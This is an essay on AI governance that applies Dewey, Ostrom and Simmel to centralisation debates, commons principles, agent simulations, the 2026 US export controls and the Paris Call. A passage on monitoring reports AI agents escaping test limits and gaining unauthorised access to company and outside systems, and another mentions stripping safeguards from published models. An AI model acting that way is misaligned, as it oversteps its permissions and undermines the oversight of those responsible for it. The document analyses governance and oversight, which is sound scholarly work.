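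*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans co-wrote, reports that a debate among perspectives helps a single model to reason. Evans and colleagues go further and conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in these internal debates, in teams of people and machines, and in populations of agents that copy themselves and collaborate. They take it as given that machine intelligence will become radically more powerful, and ask only whether people will build adequate institutions for it. This is a considerable shift from the 2021 paper, which treated the pursuit of such power as a mistake, though both positions rest on the idea that no mind works alone.

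### Four comparisons with Dewey

*How AI Fails Us* comes closest to Dewey on embodied intelligence, his term for the knowledge that a society builds into its tools and customs. Siddarth and colleagues, like Dewey, deny that individuals develop their abilities unaided. OpenAI's agents fit this account too, since they learned from human writing and built on published mathematics. But Dewey never inferred that embodied intelligence resists private control, and he thought the owners of the new machinery could gain a great deal from it. A proof that mathematicians learn from might improve their judgment, as he wanted tools to do, but a system that issues decisions without explaining them would not.

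Siddarth and colleagues' view of experts is close to Dewey's but not identical. Like him, they distrust experts as a separate class, and they complain that a narrow technical elite chooses everyone's goals. They want companies to hire social scientists and critics from the start, and communities to have collective control over models built from their data. But Dewey also insisted that the public must be able to force specialists to listen. *How AI Fails Us* contains no procedure for the people affected by a laboratory to overrule or remove its leaders, and its main appeal is to researchers and funders, who already hold much of the power.

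The paper departs furthest from Dewey on the scope of the state. Dewey set no limits in advance on what a state might do to control serious indirect consequences. A public harmed by AI might want the state to license laboratories or break them up. It might even prefer one closely supervised public laboratory to a dozen private ones that were racing one another into danger. Siddarth and colleagues support regulation, but think that ethics, safety and redistribution cannot cure the basic faults of the autonomous general intelligence programme, just as a more diverse aristocracy would not have cured those of pre-revolutionary France. They reject centralization as such, whereas Dewey would have compared its consequences with those of the alternatives case by case. They come nearer to Dewey when they describe their own programme as a hypothesis that deserves further work.

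Siddarth and colleagues leave out Dewey's condition that full community requires people to meet in person. They praise Taiwan's online platforms for combining large numbers with real deliberation, and say more than half of its 24 million people have taken part. That may be a good answer to Dewey, who knew only print, telegraph and early radio. But Siddarth and colleagues don't present it as an answer, or say whether people who deliberate online form the lasting attachments he thought democracy needed.

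### A closer use of Dewey

Margaret Levi, a political scientist whom Siddarth and colleagues thank for her comments, had already co-written a more Deweyan account of digital technology. Lee, Levi and Brown (2021), in *Democratic Societal Collaboration in a Whitewater World*, begin with the problem Dewey left unsolved, how a scattered public can recognise itself. They look for projects in which people learn to govern themselves while solving a shared problem. They also want participants to develop an "expanded community of fate", in which people see their own interests as tied to those of strangers.

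Lee and colleagues take as their model two dockworkers' unions, one on the American West Coast and one in Australia. Members could vote and argue on equal terms, and their leaders had to account for what they did. The unions raised their members' living standards, and members also closed ports on behalf of distant people who could do little for them in return. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these workers already knew one another, so the unions don't show that strangers online can develop the same loyalty.

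Safecast is their best example of a digital public. After the March 2011 earthquake damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, people nearby could not tell whether their surroundings were safe. Geiger counters sold out, and existing data were patchy or unavailable. Three people with friends or family in the area brought together experts, who designed a counter that volunteers could strap to a car. A team in Tokyo built a working version in a week, and volunteers used the devices to make a public map of radiation. Safecast is very close to what Dewey wanted. The radiation was an indirect consequence of other people's decisions, and residents could be harmed by it without noticing. The counters let them see what was happening and act together.

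Safecast stayed out of the argument over nuclear power, which helped it attract churches, businesses and governments with different views. It therefore helped a public find out the facts but left others to decide what to do. It also depended on founders with exceptional contacts and expertise, while most volunteers did fairly simple work. Lee and colleagues observe that this gives much power to the few people able to start such a project.

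Experiments at a laboratory in Santa Cruz, California, aimed to spread expertise more widely. In one, beginners learned web design by building pages for charities, then taught newer members. In another, students met in person in small groups over about a month. They spent the first fifteen minutes of each meeting getting to know one another, and some of their discussions fed into a larger online debate. Dewey had tested his own ideas about learning in a school he founded in Chicago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects that school with his view of schools as central to a democratic society. The Santa Cruz projects were small pilots, and students who volunteer for them may already be unusually public-spirited.

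Lee and colleagues follow Dewey more closely than *How AI Fails Us* does on experts and community. They want institutions that use specialised knowledge but leave final power with the public through the vote, and they combine online tools with in-person meetings. They look beyond Ostrom because they consider her model better suited to fairly similar people sharing a physical resource.

Their account is weaker on the ownership of technology. Süß, in *Book Review*, praises the chapter but objects that the volume it appears in neglects the power involved in owning, designing and controlling digital systems. Safecast largely avoided this problem because volunteers could build an open-source counter from a kit. OpenAI's model could not have been made that way, so a public that needed such a model to understand its situation would have to rely on the company or persuade a government to intervene.

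## 2020 to 2026: Ostrom's polycentric governance applied to AI

Since 2020, writers on AI governance have disagreed about whether one international body should have the power to restrain AI companies or many institutions should share it. The answer affects who can correct a regulator's mistakes. Those who favour sharing the power often cite Elinor Ostrom, but her work supports them only as far as AI resembles what she studied, and the resemblance is weaker than they tend to assume.

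### The case for a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for guidance in the history of treaties and international organisations. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues.

They find that political power and cost favour centralization. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided anything that might conflict with its rules. Poorer countries and charities can also take part more easily in one institution than in dozens. Separate treaties may work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

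However, central institutions are slow to build. In trade talks, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body is also easier to capture, because lobbyists have only one target. Its failure could discredit later attempts, and its members must choose between strict rules, which keep powerful states out, and weak rules, which achieve little.

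Cihon and colleagues think "forum shopping", in which governments choose the institution that suits them, could help or hurt AI governance. Campaigners against landmines escaped a deadlock by moving to a new forum, but a powerful state can move an issue to a forum that cannot act on it.

They argue that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but a badly designed one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and organise themselves to fill gaps.

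Vincent Ostrom's definition of polycentric governance requires shared rules as well as independent centres, so a hundred forums with no rules in common would not meet it. A central AI body with limited powers could supply such rules and still belong to a polycentric order, much as the WTO supplies rules to governments that remain independent.

### How the debate has moved

Governments have built many institutions to govern AI, but no central one. *Global AI governance*, by Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), treated the existing international regimes as a promising foundation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a body proposed by China, summarises a 2025 study of more than a hundred institutions concerned with AI. The researchers found that these institutions were concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and little division of labour among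 them.

Some see this variety as a strength. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and recommends a distributed network. Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, published a book in 2025 that rejects the search for a single blueprint. Chesterman reviews the book in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) and agrees that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from one another.

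Chesterman objects that Maas neglects power. The book uses the word "we" more than 400 times without settling who would carry out its proposals. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Neither the states nor the companies necessarily have a reason to use their power for a common end. Chesterman also cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

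Overlapping institutions may also cover only the easier part of the problem. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) finds them in commercial AI, where standards bodies, regulators and corporate ethics boards deal with the same products, but it finds opposed security blocs in military and strategic AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) adds that the United States, the European Union and China use similar words about AI safety but apply them to different things. If so, their officials could sign the same text without adjusting to one another.

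The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that weak rules can be worse than none, because they create a false sense of security and reduce the pressure for real regulation. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements currently untenable politically for both the United States and China. The debate has therefore shifted from how many institutions there should be to whether any of them can bind the most important companies and states.

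### Who would decide under the new proposals

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer the most practical answer. They observe that AI companies build systems and decide when to release them, while outside evaluators can only look and warn. They would divide control as follows:

- Inside the company, a named person decides whether to train, release or keep running a system. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the decision challenges it beforehand, and the company records the challenge.
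- An outside supervisor reads the full record and has the authority to stop the system.
- The public reads a summary, which includes the name of anyone who overrode a warning.
- Investors, regulators and businesses that use the system answer the same questions about their own decisions.

When these people disagree, a refusal takes precedence. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. They also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long evaluators take to check it. Suppose a company builds a new version every 30 days, and evaluators check one version at a time, taking 45 days for each. After 360 days, the company has built 12 versions and the evaluators have checked only 8.

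The plan would start with publication, which a company can do alone, then move to contracts that give the supervisor real power to stop, and then to law. Starting this way avoids the long negotiations that Cihon and colleagues feared. But publication gives outsiders no new power, and a company has little reason to sign a contract that might delay it while its rivals carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they examined, such as the football referee, began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they examined mostly rules that caught on, so the count doesn't show how often a rule adopted by one party fails to spread. Ostrom's list of long-lasting institutions had the same limitation.

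Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, stays closer to Ostrom's texts. He divides AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy) and asks which of Ostrom's eight design principles the institutions in each layer satisfy. Different people would control each layer:

- Trustees or the members of a cooperative decide who may train on their pooled data.
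- Public agencies allocate time on shared supercomputers.
- Hospitals or other bodies train a model together by "federated learning", which lets each keep its own raw data.
- Open collaborations decide how to build and license a model.

Under Ostrom's principles, members would take disputes to a low-cost local forum. That suits a quarrel between two members of a data cooperative. But suppose the cooperative withdraws its consent after a public agency's supercomputer has trained a model on the data. Neither body's local forum has authority over the other body, so somebody above both must decide. Garrido-Merchán recognizes that the layers depend on one another and argues that pooling only one is fragile. A community that publishes a model but rents all its computing power from a large company still depends on that company.

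*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) borrows from American federalism. It distinguishes four "societal actors", including the state and private enterprises, and proposes balancing their powers. Countries would try different balances but coordinate to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power. This coordination is an important concession to supporters of centralization, because preventing a catastrophe may require common rules even when almost everything else benefits from variety. The proposal does not resolve the hardest conflict, which is that governments will disagree about which concentrations of power are catastrophic, especially when the power is their own.

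### Which part of AI is a common-pool resource?

Ostrom's evidence came mainly from common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes. Economists call a resource a club good if its owners can restrict it to members and use doesn't deplete it. A public good isn't depleted by use either, but it is hard to restrict. A private good is easy to restrict, and use depletes it.

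| Resource | Is it hard to exclude users? | Does use deplete it? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the open web | Fairly hard | No, though heavy copying strains servers | Public good |
| Computing power | No | Yes | Private good |
| Safety from AI disasters | Yes | No | Public good |
| Remaining margin of acceptable risk | Yes | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Secret model weights | No | No | Club good |
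| Published model weights | Yes | No | Public good |

Training data fail the second test, because copying a web page leaves it intact. Garrido-Merchán argues that data still count as a commons because they depend on limited labour to curate them, document them and defend their licences. But public goods can also depend on limited labour, as a lighthouse depends on its keeper. As with the online archives that Hess and Ostrom discussed, the main task is to get people to contribute, not to take less. A data host with limited bandwidth does have a common-pool problem if it can't keep out automated copying programs.

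Computing power is the easiest resource to exclude users from. Garrido-Merchán reports that chips are detectable and countable, and come from a very concentrated supply chain. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another, so a group sharing a supercomputer needs rules for dividing its time, but it can enforce them by closing accounts. The water that cools a data centre may be a better match for Ostrom's work, because if it comes from an aquifer that many people pump, it is the kind of resource she studied for her doctorate.

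Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. While a company keeps them secret, it can charge for access to them. Answering a customer's question uses chips but doesn't wear out the weights. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. Publication therefore changes them from a club good to a public good, and they are not a common-pool resource in either case.

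Shared safety is the most interesting case. My neighbour's protection from an AI disaster doesn't reduce mine, so safety itself is a public good. But each developer who takes a risk uses up some of the risk that a society is willing to bear. Suppose governments allow a 1% chance of disaster a year in total, and each developer independently adds 0.2%. Five developers produce a total risk of

1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 1.0%,

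which uses up the whole margin. Ten developers produce about 2.0%. No developer can reserve part of the margin for itself, and each gains from using more of it, like a herder adding animals to a meadow.

But this resource differs from a meadow in ways that matter for Ostrom's solutions. Herders can count each other's animals, but nobody can measure how much risk a developer has added. One developer could also cause the whole disaster at once, whereas overgrazing ruins a meadow gradually. And governments haven't agreed on the size of the margin, so developers have no common limit to keep to.

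### The eight principles in a company and an open-source community

In this comparison, the company is a frontier developer, meaning it builds the most capable models, and everyone who shares the risk has a stake in its rules. The open-source community publishes a model that others may copy and change.

1. Clear boundaries. A company knows exactly who may use its model, but no boundary identifies the people it might harm. An open-source community usually knows who may change the official version. It can't limit who uses the copies.
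2. Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in proportion to benefits. A company collects the profits and spreads the risk over people who receive none. Contributors to an open model give labour and get a shared tool in return, but may need outside help with the largest cost. The BigScience workshop, for example, trained its language model on publicly granted supercomputers.
3. A say in the rules. Owners set a company's rules, and Garrido-Merchán says this principle most sharply separates a firm from a commons. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, complains that a few firms are writing rules for public life without citizens. Open-source contributors can argue about a rule or start a rival version, but most people whom the model affects are not contributors.
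4. Monitoring. Companies do a good deal of this, though mostly of themselves. Anyone can inspect an open community's published code. Nobody can watch what people do with private copies.
5. Graduated sanctions. A company can warn a customer, limit the account and finally close it. No comparable scale of penalties applies to the company when it endangers outsiders. A community can reject someone's work or remove their right to contribute, but has little hold over a stranger who misuses a copy.
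6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes. Customers can complain to a company, while outsiders who object to a release may have only the press or the courts. Open-source projects often settle technical disputes in public discussion, with the maintainers deciding.
7. Freedom to organise. Companies and open-source foundations both have legal recognition. Governments can still override their rules, as the American government did in June 2026.
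8. Nested organisations. A company's internal safety team should fit into national and international oversight, but the levels above the company are thin. Open projects build on one another without necessarily belonging to any larger body that can make decisions for them.

Monitoring has improved most, though recent incidents show that it still needs much improvement. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of their tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside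 evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.

Such evaluators only partly resemble Valencia's ditch-riders, because the ditch-riders worked for the farmers. An evaluator who can't stop a release and doesn't answer to the people at risk provides information but no control. It is also hard to tell who inside a company would act on that information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one company's safety plan for describing a three-stage process without enough detail on which bodies carry it out.

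The open community has a different weakness. Even when it is well run, it can't apply Ostrom's monitoring and sanctions where they matter most for safety. People can strip the safeguards from a published model, using a technique called "abliteration", and the contributors who wrote those safeguards may never find out. The community's governance can look stronger than it is because it satisfies several of Ostrom's principles well among its contributors.

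### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents might govern a commons themselves. Researchers began to test this with the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In GovSim, language-model agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each month they privately choose how much to take, then talk.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains the central measure, the sustainability threshold, which is the most the group can take in one month without leaving less for the next. For example, suppose a full lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double up to that limit. The threshold is 50 tons, or 10 for each of five agents. If each takes 12 instead, the group removes 60 tons and the remaining 40 grow to 80. Taking 60 again leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month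 the agents take everything.

In the original experiments, all but the most capable models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of cases. Communication was critical to success, as it had been in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiments with people.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closer to Ostrom's subject by letting agents change their own institutions. These are the results for one version of the game, with the models set to reason before answering. Inequality runs from 0%, when all agents receive the same amount, to 100%, when one receives everything.

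| Model | Survival rate | Average number of surviving agents | Efficiency | Inequality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 1.4 | 62.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60% | 1.4 | 45.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60% | 1.6 | 41.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 40% | 0.8 | 53.7% | 14.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 0.8 | 39.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 0.2 | 43.8% | 5.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20% | 0.4 | 37.8% | 31.1% |
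| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0.0 | 19.0% | 3.4% |

Neither the power to change the rules nor equal sharing guaranteed success. The agents based on Qwen 3.5 Flash shared most equally but lasted only 2.8 rounds on average. The survival rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five runs per model, so small differences mean little. Even the gap between 60% and zero is weak evidence. If two models were equally good and three of their ten runs survived, all three would belong to the first model about 8% of the time by chance (10 of 120 arrangements). Stronger models might also do much better.

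Relationships among agents may matter as well as ability. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with groups of three or five agents that have assigned relationships. Each run lasts up to 12 simulated months, and each condition has five runs. All agents in a group use the same model, one of four tested, so that differences in ability don't create leaders or victims. This makes the effect of relationships easier to isolate, but it removes the unequal power that critics of Ostrom found in real villages.

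The simulations test whether agents can work out a sustainable limit and agree to keep to it. They provide much less evidence about how to govern AI companies. Valencia's farmers had land and reputations to protect, whereas an agent's only stake in the lake is the goal the experimenter gives it.

### June 2026: one government turns off two models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order to set up a system in which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was supposed to be voluntary. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies would build a secret test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other computer security tasks.

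Ten days later the government took a much blunter step, issuing an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company responded by disabling both models for every customer.

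In AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic says the directive did not specify the security concerns. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. A senior government official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

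PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI was also affected, agreeing to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a handful of organisations approved by the White House. Axios's *AI+ Government* calls these interventions a "shadow AI policy" because the administration acted case by case without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Just Security had pointed out that the June order created no mandatory licensing and that the president could not lawfully create it without statutory authority.

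The argument for the government's action is that someone had the power to cut off access quickly. If the models really were dangerous, a long negotiation among equals might have left them available to attackers. But the directive was a poor example of graduated sanctions, because it affected every user at once and came with no published reasons. Users in other countries lost access and had no say in the decision. Vincent Ostrom accepted unequal power in a polycentric order as long as those who enforce the rules must also obey them, but people can't hold officials to a framework that they aren't allowed to read.

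### November 2026: the Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November took nearly the opposite approach. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories, and says that others may join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the company Sakana AI.

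The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. They commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise ways to shut down models under their control, and support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they leave much of the detail open, including whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover.

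The Paris Call sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also sets no common limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, considers the declaration too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The published texts differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

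France's position shows how governments can choose between forums. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France had not signed. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration, which cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork. This could be the mutual adjustment that a polycentric order needs, or the start of another overlapping process.

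AI governance in late 2026 looks poor but not hopeless by the three signs that Cihon and colleagues proposed to watch. American controls conflicted with other countries' interest in access. The Paris signatories want to coordinate their evaluations and have identified several gaps, such as incident reporting, but have not yet filled them.

Governance of AI is therefore fragmented worldwide. The American government is the dominant centre for models made in the United States, but China has its own developers and institutions. This arrangement is not polycentric in Vincent Ostrom's sense because its many formally independent centres, some of which adjust to one another, lack shared rules that bind the strongest. The Paris Call could begin to supply such rules if its members agreed on risk limits, a timetable and a way to settle disputes, and if the United States and China accepted them.

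### Is the borrowing faithful to Ostrom?

Writers on AI mostly report Ostrom's ideas correctly, but they are less careful about the conditions she attached to them. Garrido-Merchán states all eight of her principles accurately and admits that computing power is much harder to share than knowledge. But he calls the principles part of a "validated institutional grammar", although Ostrom described her list as speculative and later reviewers found good but uneven support for it. He relies on nested organisations to extend local commons to a whole AI ecosystem, though nesting had the weakest statistical link to success of the eight principles. He also equates nesting with polycentricity, although polycentricity also allows institutions to cross one another's boundaries.

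*The Digital Gorilla* cites Elinor Ostrom for the idea of overlapping centres, and rightly expects some tasks to need coordination. But overlap alone does not provide the monitoring and enforceable agreements that her successful cases depended on. Cihon and colleagues use polycentric governance to argue for experimentation, as she did. They then link it to other scholars' faith that an "invisible hand" will sort institutions out, but this comparison omits the shared rules that Vincent Ostrom insisted on.

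The loosest use of the term comes from work on AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines polycentric governance as governance that emerges from independent participants without a central authority, for example when they voluntarily adopt the same identity system. It reserves "federated" for organisations bound by a common framework, which is closer to what the Ostroms meant by polycentric governance. The irrigators Elinor Ostrom studied had boundaries, guards, fines and a court, so a reader who relied on the new definition might wrongly think her evidence supports voluntary cooperation among strangers.

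*Who Can Say No?* is more faithful to Ostrom in practice because it gives particular people the power to check and stop a decision. It also acknowledges that publication is only a start. But it does not settle whether its proposed supervisor would work for the people who bear the consequences, which is Ostrom's question about monitors.

Advocates of polycentric AI governance would do better to borrow from the 1961 article on cities than from *Governing the Commons*. AI companies and governments resemble towns whose smog and sewage cross their borders more than farmers who share a canal. The article's advice to match each authority to the people its decisions affect, and to provide somewhere to settle disputes, doesn't depend on AI being a common-pool resource. But the article offers a theory of how to design governments, and advocates who rely on it can't use Ostrom's evidence from fisheries,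 forests and canals to support AI policy.

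## 2024 to 2026: The three thinkers combined against a single intelligence

Writers on AI governance mostly cite Ostrom alone, much as the designers of digital identity relied on Simmel and *How AI Fails Us* cited only Dewey. *Plurality*, the book that Weyl and Tang published with a community of volunteers in 2024, comes closest to a single theory, but it combines only Simmel and Dewey. Its chapter on social thought, *Connected Society*, draws on both and never mentions Ostrom.

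### How the book joins Simmel to Dewey

Weyl and Tang begin with three institutions that liberal democracies share: private property, official identity documents, and one person, one vote. They argue that each treats society as a mass of interchangeable individuals under a single state, an outlook they call "monist atomism". They use Henry George to criticise private property, Simmel to criticise identity documents, and Dewey to criticise one person, one vote. In George's story, a settler claims a plot on an empty plain. Later arrivals settle nearby for company and to share wells and schools, and after a few generations the settler's descendants own the middle of a city that other people built.

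Weyl and Tang link Simmel to Dewey through a kind of person they call a "mirror". New technology makes people depend on one another before they realise it, so somebody has to notice and tell them. Weyl and Tang expect mirrors to be people whose group memberships conflict. A railway clerk from a farming family, for instance, might see that freight rates were ruining farms before the railway's managers or the farmers did. The mirror explains the problem, a public forms and takes charge, and the mirror withdraws, as George Washington did when he went home to Mount Vernon.

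This is the most original idea in the chapter. Simmel had no theory of publics, and Dewey left the work of discovering them to social inquiry and the press. But Weyl and Tang's examples, such as union leaders and the founders of rural electricity cooperatives, don't show that crossing memberships made these people notice new publics. It is also doubtful that founders would withdraw. In the passage from Dewey that opens the chapter, officials of a dying public keep its "power and lust of possession", and there is no obvious reason founders would act differently.

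Weyl and Tang credit Dewey with the term "emergent publics", though his word in that passage is "inchoate". An inchoate public already exists and suffers, whereas "emergent" draws attention to the organisation that someone is about to found. In *Plurality*'s *Social Markets*, they imagine new democratic bodies for governing technology that "emerge as frequently as start-ups". Dewey complained that there were too many publics, so he might have doubted that people could keep track of these new bodies.

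### Ostrom's absence

George argued that a landowner has no right to value that a whole community created, but he didn't settle who does. Weyl and Tang ask who should own the enormous value of land around San Francisco. Homeowners were merely lucky, the local cities tend to block building, and the universities relied on federal money. Weyl and Tang conclude that the value belongs in differing degrees to many overlapping groups, but they don't say who should set the shares. Ostrom would have been useful to them here, because she spent much of her career on how groups settle such questions.

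*Plurality* returns to Ostrom's subject in *Property and Contract*, which deals with shared data, storage and computing power but doesn't cite her. Weyl and Tang observe that no contract can list every future use of someone's genetic data, so people who share data need an organisation to act for them. They also want norms or laws to stop one member from disclosing shared data alone, much as unions forbid a member to break a strike. These proposals include a boundary and a rule, but Weyl and Tang don't say who monitors the members or what happens after a first offence, as Ostrom's work would have prompted them to do. The Bennett School (2020) had already recommended her design principles as a starting point for data, but warned that they need reinterpreting because data don't run out.

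Anyone who wants a combined theory therefore has to add Ostrom from the movement's other writings and check that she fits.

### The case against a unified planner

In *Living in a ⿻ World*, Weyl and Tang turn to the unified AI planner that they think technocrats hope for. The argument in this chapter of *Plurality* runs roughly as follows:

1. Technocrats and libertarians both assume that universal laws acting on simple units explain the world.
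2. In the twentieth century, mathematics, physics and biology advanced by giving up this assumption.
3. Societies are complex too, so a planner that relies on one model will misunderstand them.
4. A planner that offers everyone "unbiased" answers will ignore or erase the differences among groups, which are a source of progress.

Some of the support comes from proofs that prediction has limits. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can settle every question about arithmetic, and Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical problem. A computer could solve other problems, but only after an impractically long time. Chaos is the limit that matters most to a planner. If the error in a forecast starts at a millionth of the quantity being forecast and doubles every day, it will be as large as the quantity itself after 20 days,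 because 2²⁰ is about a million. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days.

But these limits also apply to a market, a city council or a thousand separately owned machines. None of them could forecast the fortieth day either, and Gödel's theorem holds for a committee's axioms as well as a planner's. A planner can also manage without long forecasts by acting, observing the result and correcting it, as a thermostat does. The mathematics is therefore an argument against a planner that decides everything in advance and ignores the results. It supports Dewey's advice to treat policies as hypotheses, but it doesn't show how many experimenters there should be.

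Buterin contributed a counterexample to the chapter. Large numbers sometimes make a system easier to manage because its irregularities average out. The motion of three bodies under gravity can be too chaotic to predict, yet engineers manage trillions of gas molecules by measuring temperature and pressure. Societies behave both ways. An insurer can estimate quite well how many of a million customers will die next year, but nobody can reliably predict which small protest will bring down a government.

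Norbert Wiener, the last thinker discussed in *Connected Society*, considered a science of society necessary but could not believe it possible. He thought science succeeds because people live at a scale far above the particles it studies, whereas they live inside the societies they want to study. Weyl and Tang report this doubt without answering it. If Wiener was right, his doubt undermines both central planning and the hope that a formula such as the correlation discount will repair democracy.

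Weyl and Tang have better evidence from research on science. They cite work by Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans, who found in 2019 that scientific communities produce more reliable results when they consist of mostly independent teams with varied methods than when the same people keep working together. This is an advantage of decentralization, but the successful teams mostly did not overlap. Weyl and Tang usually favour overlapping groups because shared members help groups cooperate, but those members can also carry a mistake from one group to the next. A plural society would need some separate groups to check claims, as well as overlapping groups to agree on what to do.

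The argument's last step, that a unified planner would erase differences, depends on how much detail the planner can handle. Weyl and Tang explain in *Connected Society* that the welfare programmes of the last century would have struggled without "a single, flat, clear database of entitlements". AI makes messy records much easier to use, so a machine planner would have less reason than the ministries of that time to force people into a few categories. It could even give each town a different answer. The remaining danger is that the planner would decide which differences count. For example, if it classified a small language as an accent, the speakers could do little about it.

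### Where the three disagree

Ostrom's irrigators knew who had a right to water, whereas Weyl and Tang lean towards degrees of membership, in which people can belong to an organisation to different extents, with benefits and duties to match. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin traces this idea to Ken Suzuki's *Smooth Society and its Enemies*.

These ideas can be reconciled, because a boundary can be clear and still allow degrees of membership. Valencia had two grades of water right, and farmers knew which land had which. Degrees of membership cause trouble when people can't tell what anyone's degree is. Buterin describes systems that would give an account voting power in proportion to a trustworthiness score based on several factors. Ostrom's farmers could notice when a neighbour had too much water, but if a formula recalculated this score every week from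 data about who knows whom, members would struggle to check even their own voting power.

Dewey and Ostrom disagree about outside interference, though less than their principles suggest. Both would probably let outsiders step in if a village forest group kept women out of its meetings. But Dewey presumes no group is exempt from interference, whereas Ostrom starts out wary of it because she had seen officials replace working rules they didn't understand. Her caution suits a forest, where damage is usually slow and visible. Dewey is the better guide for regulating an AI developer whose first serious mistake might be irreversible, because a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late.

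Weyl and Tang's policy chapter, as *Plurality*'s *Description and Summaries* outlines it, gives nation states and companies a "supporting role" while transnational public networks tax digital services to pay for shared infrastructure. But to make the world's richest companies pay tax, a network would need powers that only states now have.

Simmel is the hardest of the three to use in support of a programme of cooperation. Weyl and Tang compare diversity to a fuel that can either explode or drive an engine, which suggests that good design could turn most conflict into something useful. But Simmel thought people join groups partly for the rivalry, and he expected the individual's struggle with society to last for ever. The hope that bridges between groups will bring progress comes from Allen, and Simmel's account of crossing circles gives no guarantee that they will.

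Weyl and Tang think markets are the best way to coordinate people who have little in common, whereas *Democracy, Markets and the Commons* observes that Elinor Ostrom rarely discusses the market. Her work doesn't rule out their view, but it offers little evidence for it.

### From a plural society to plural AI

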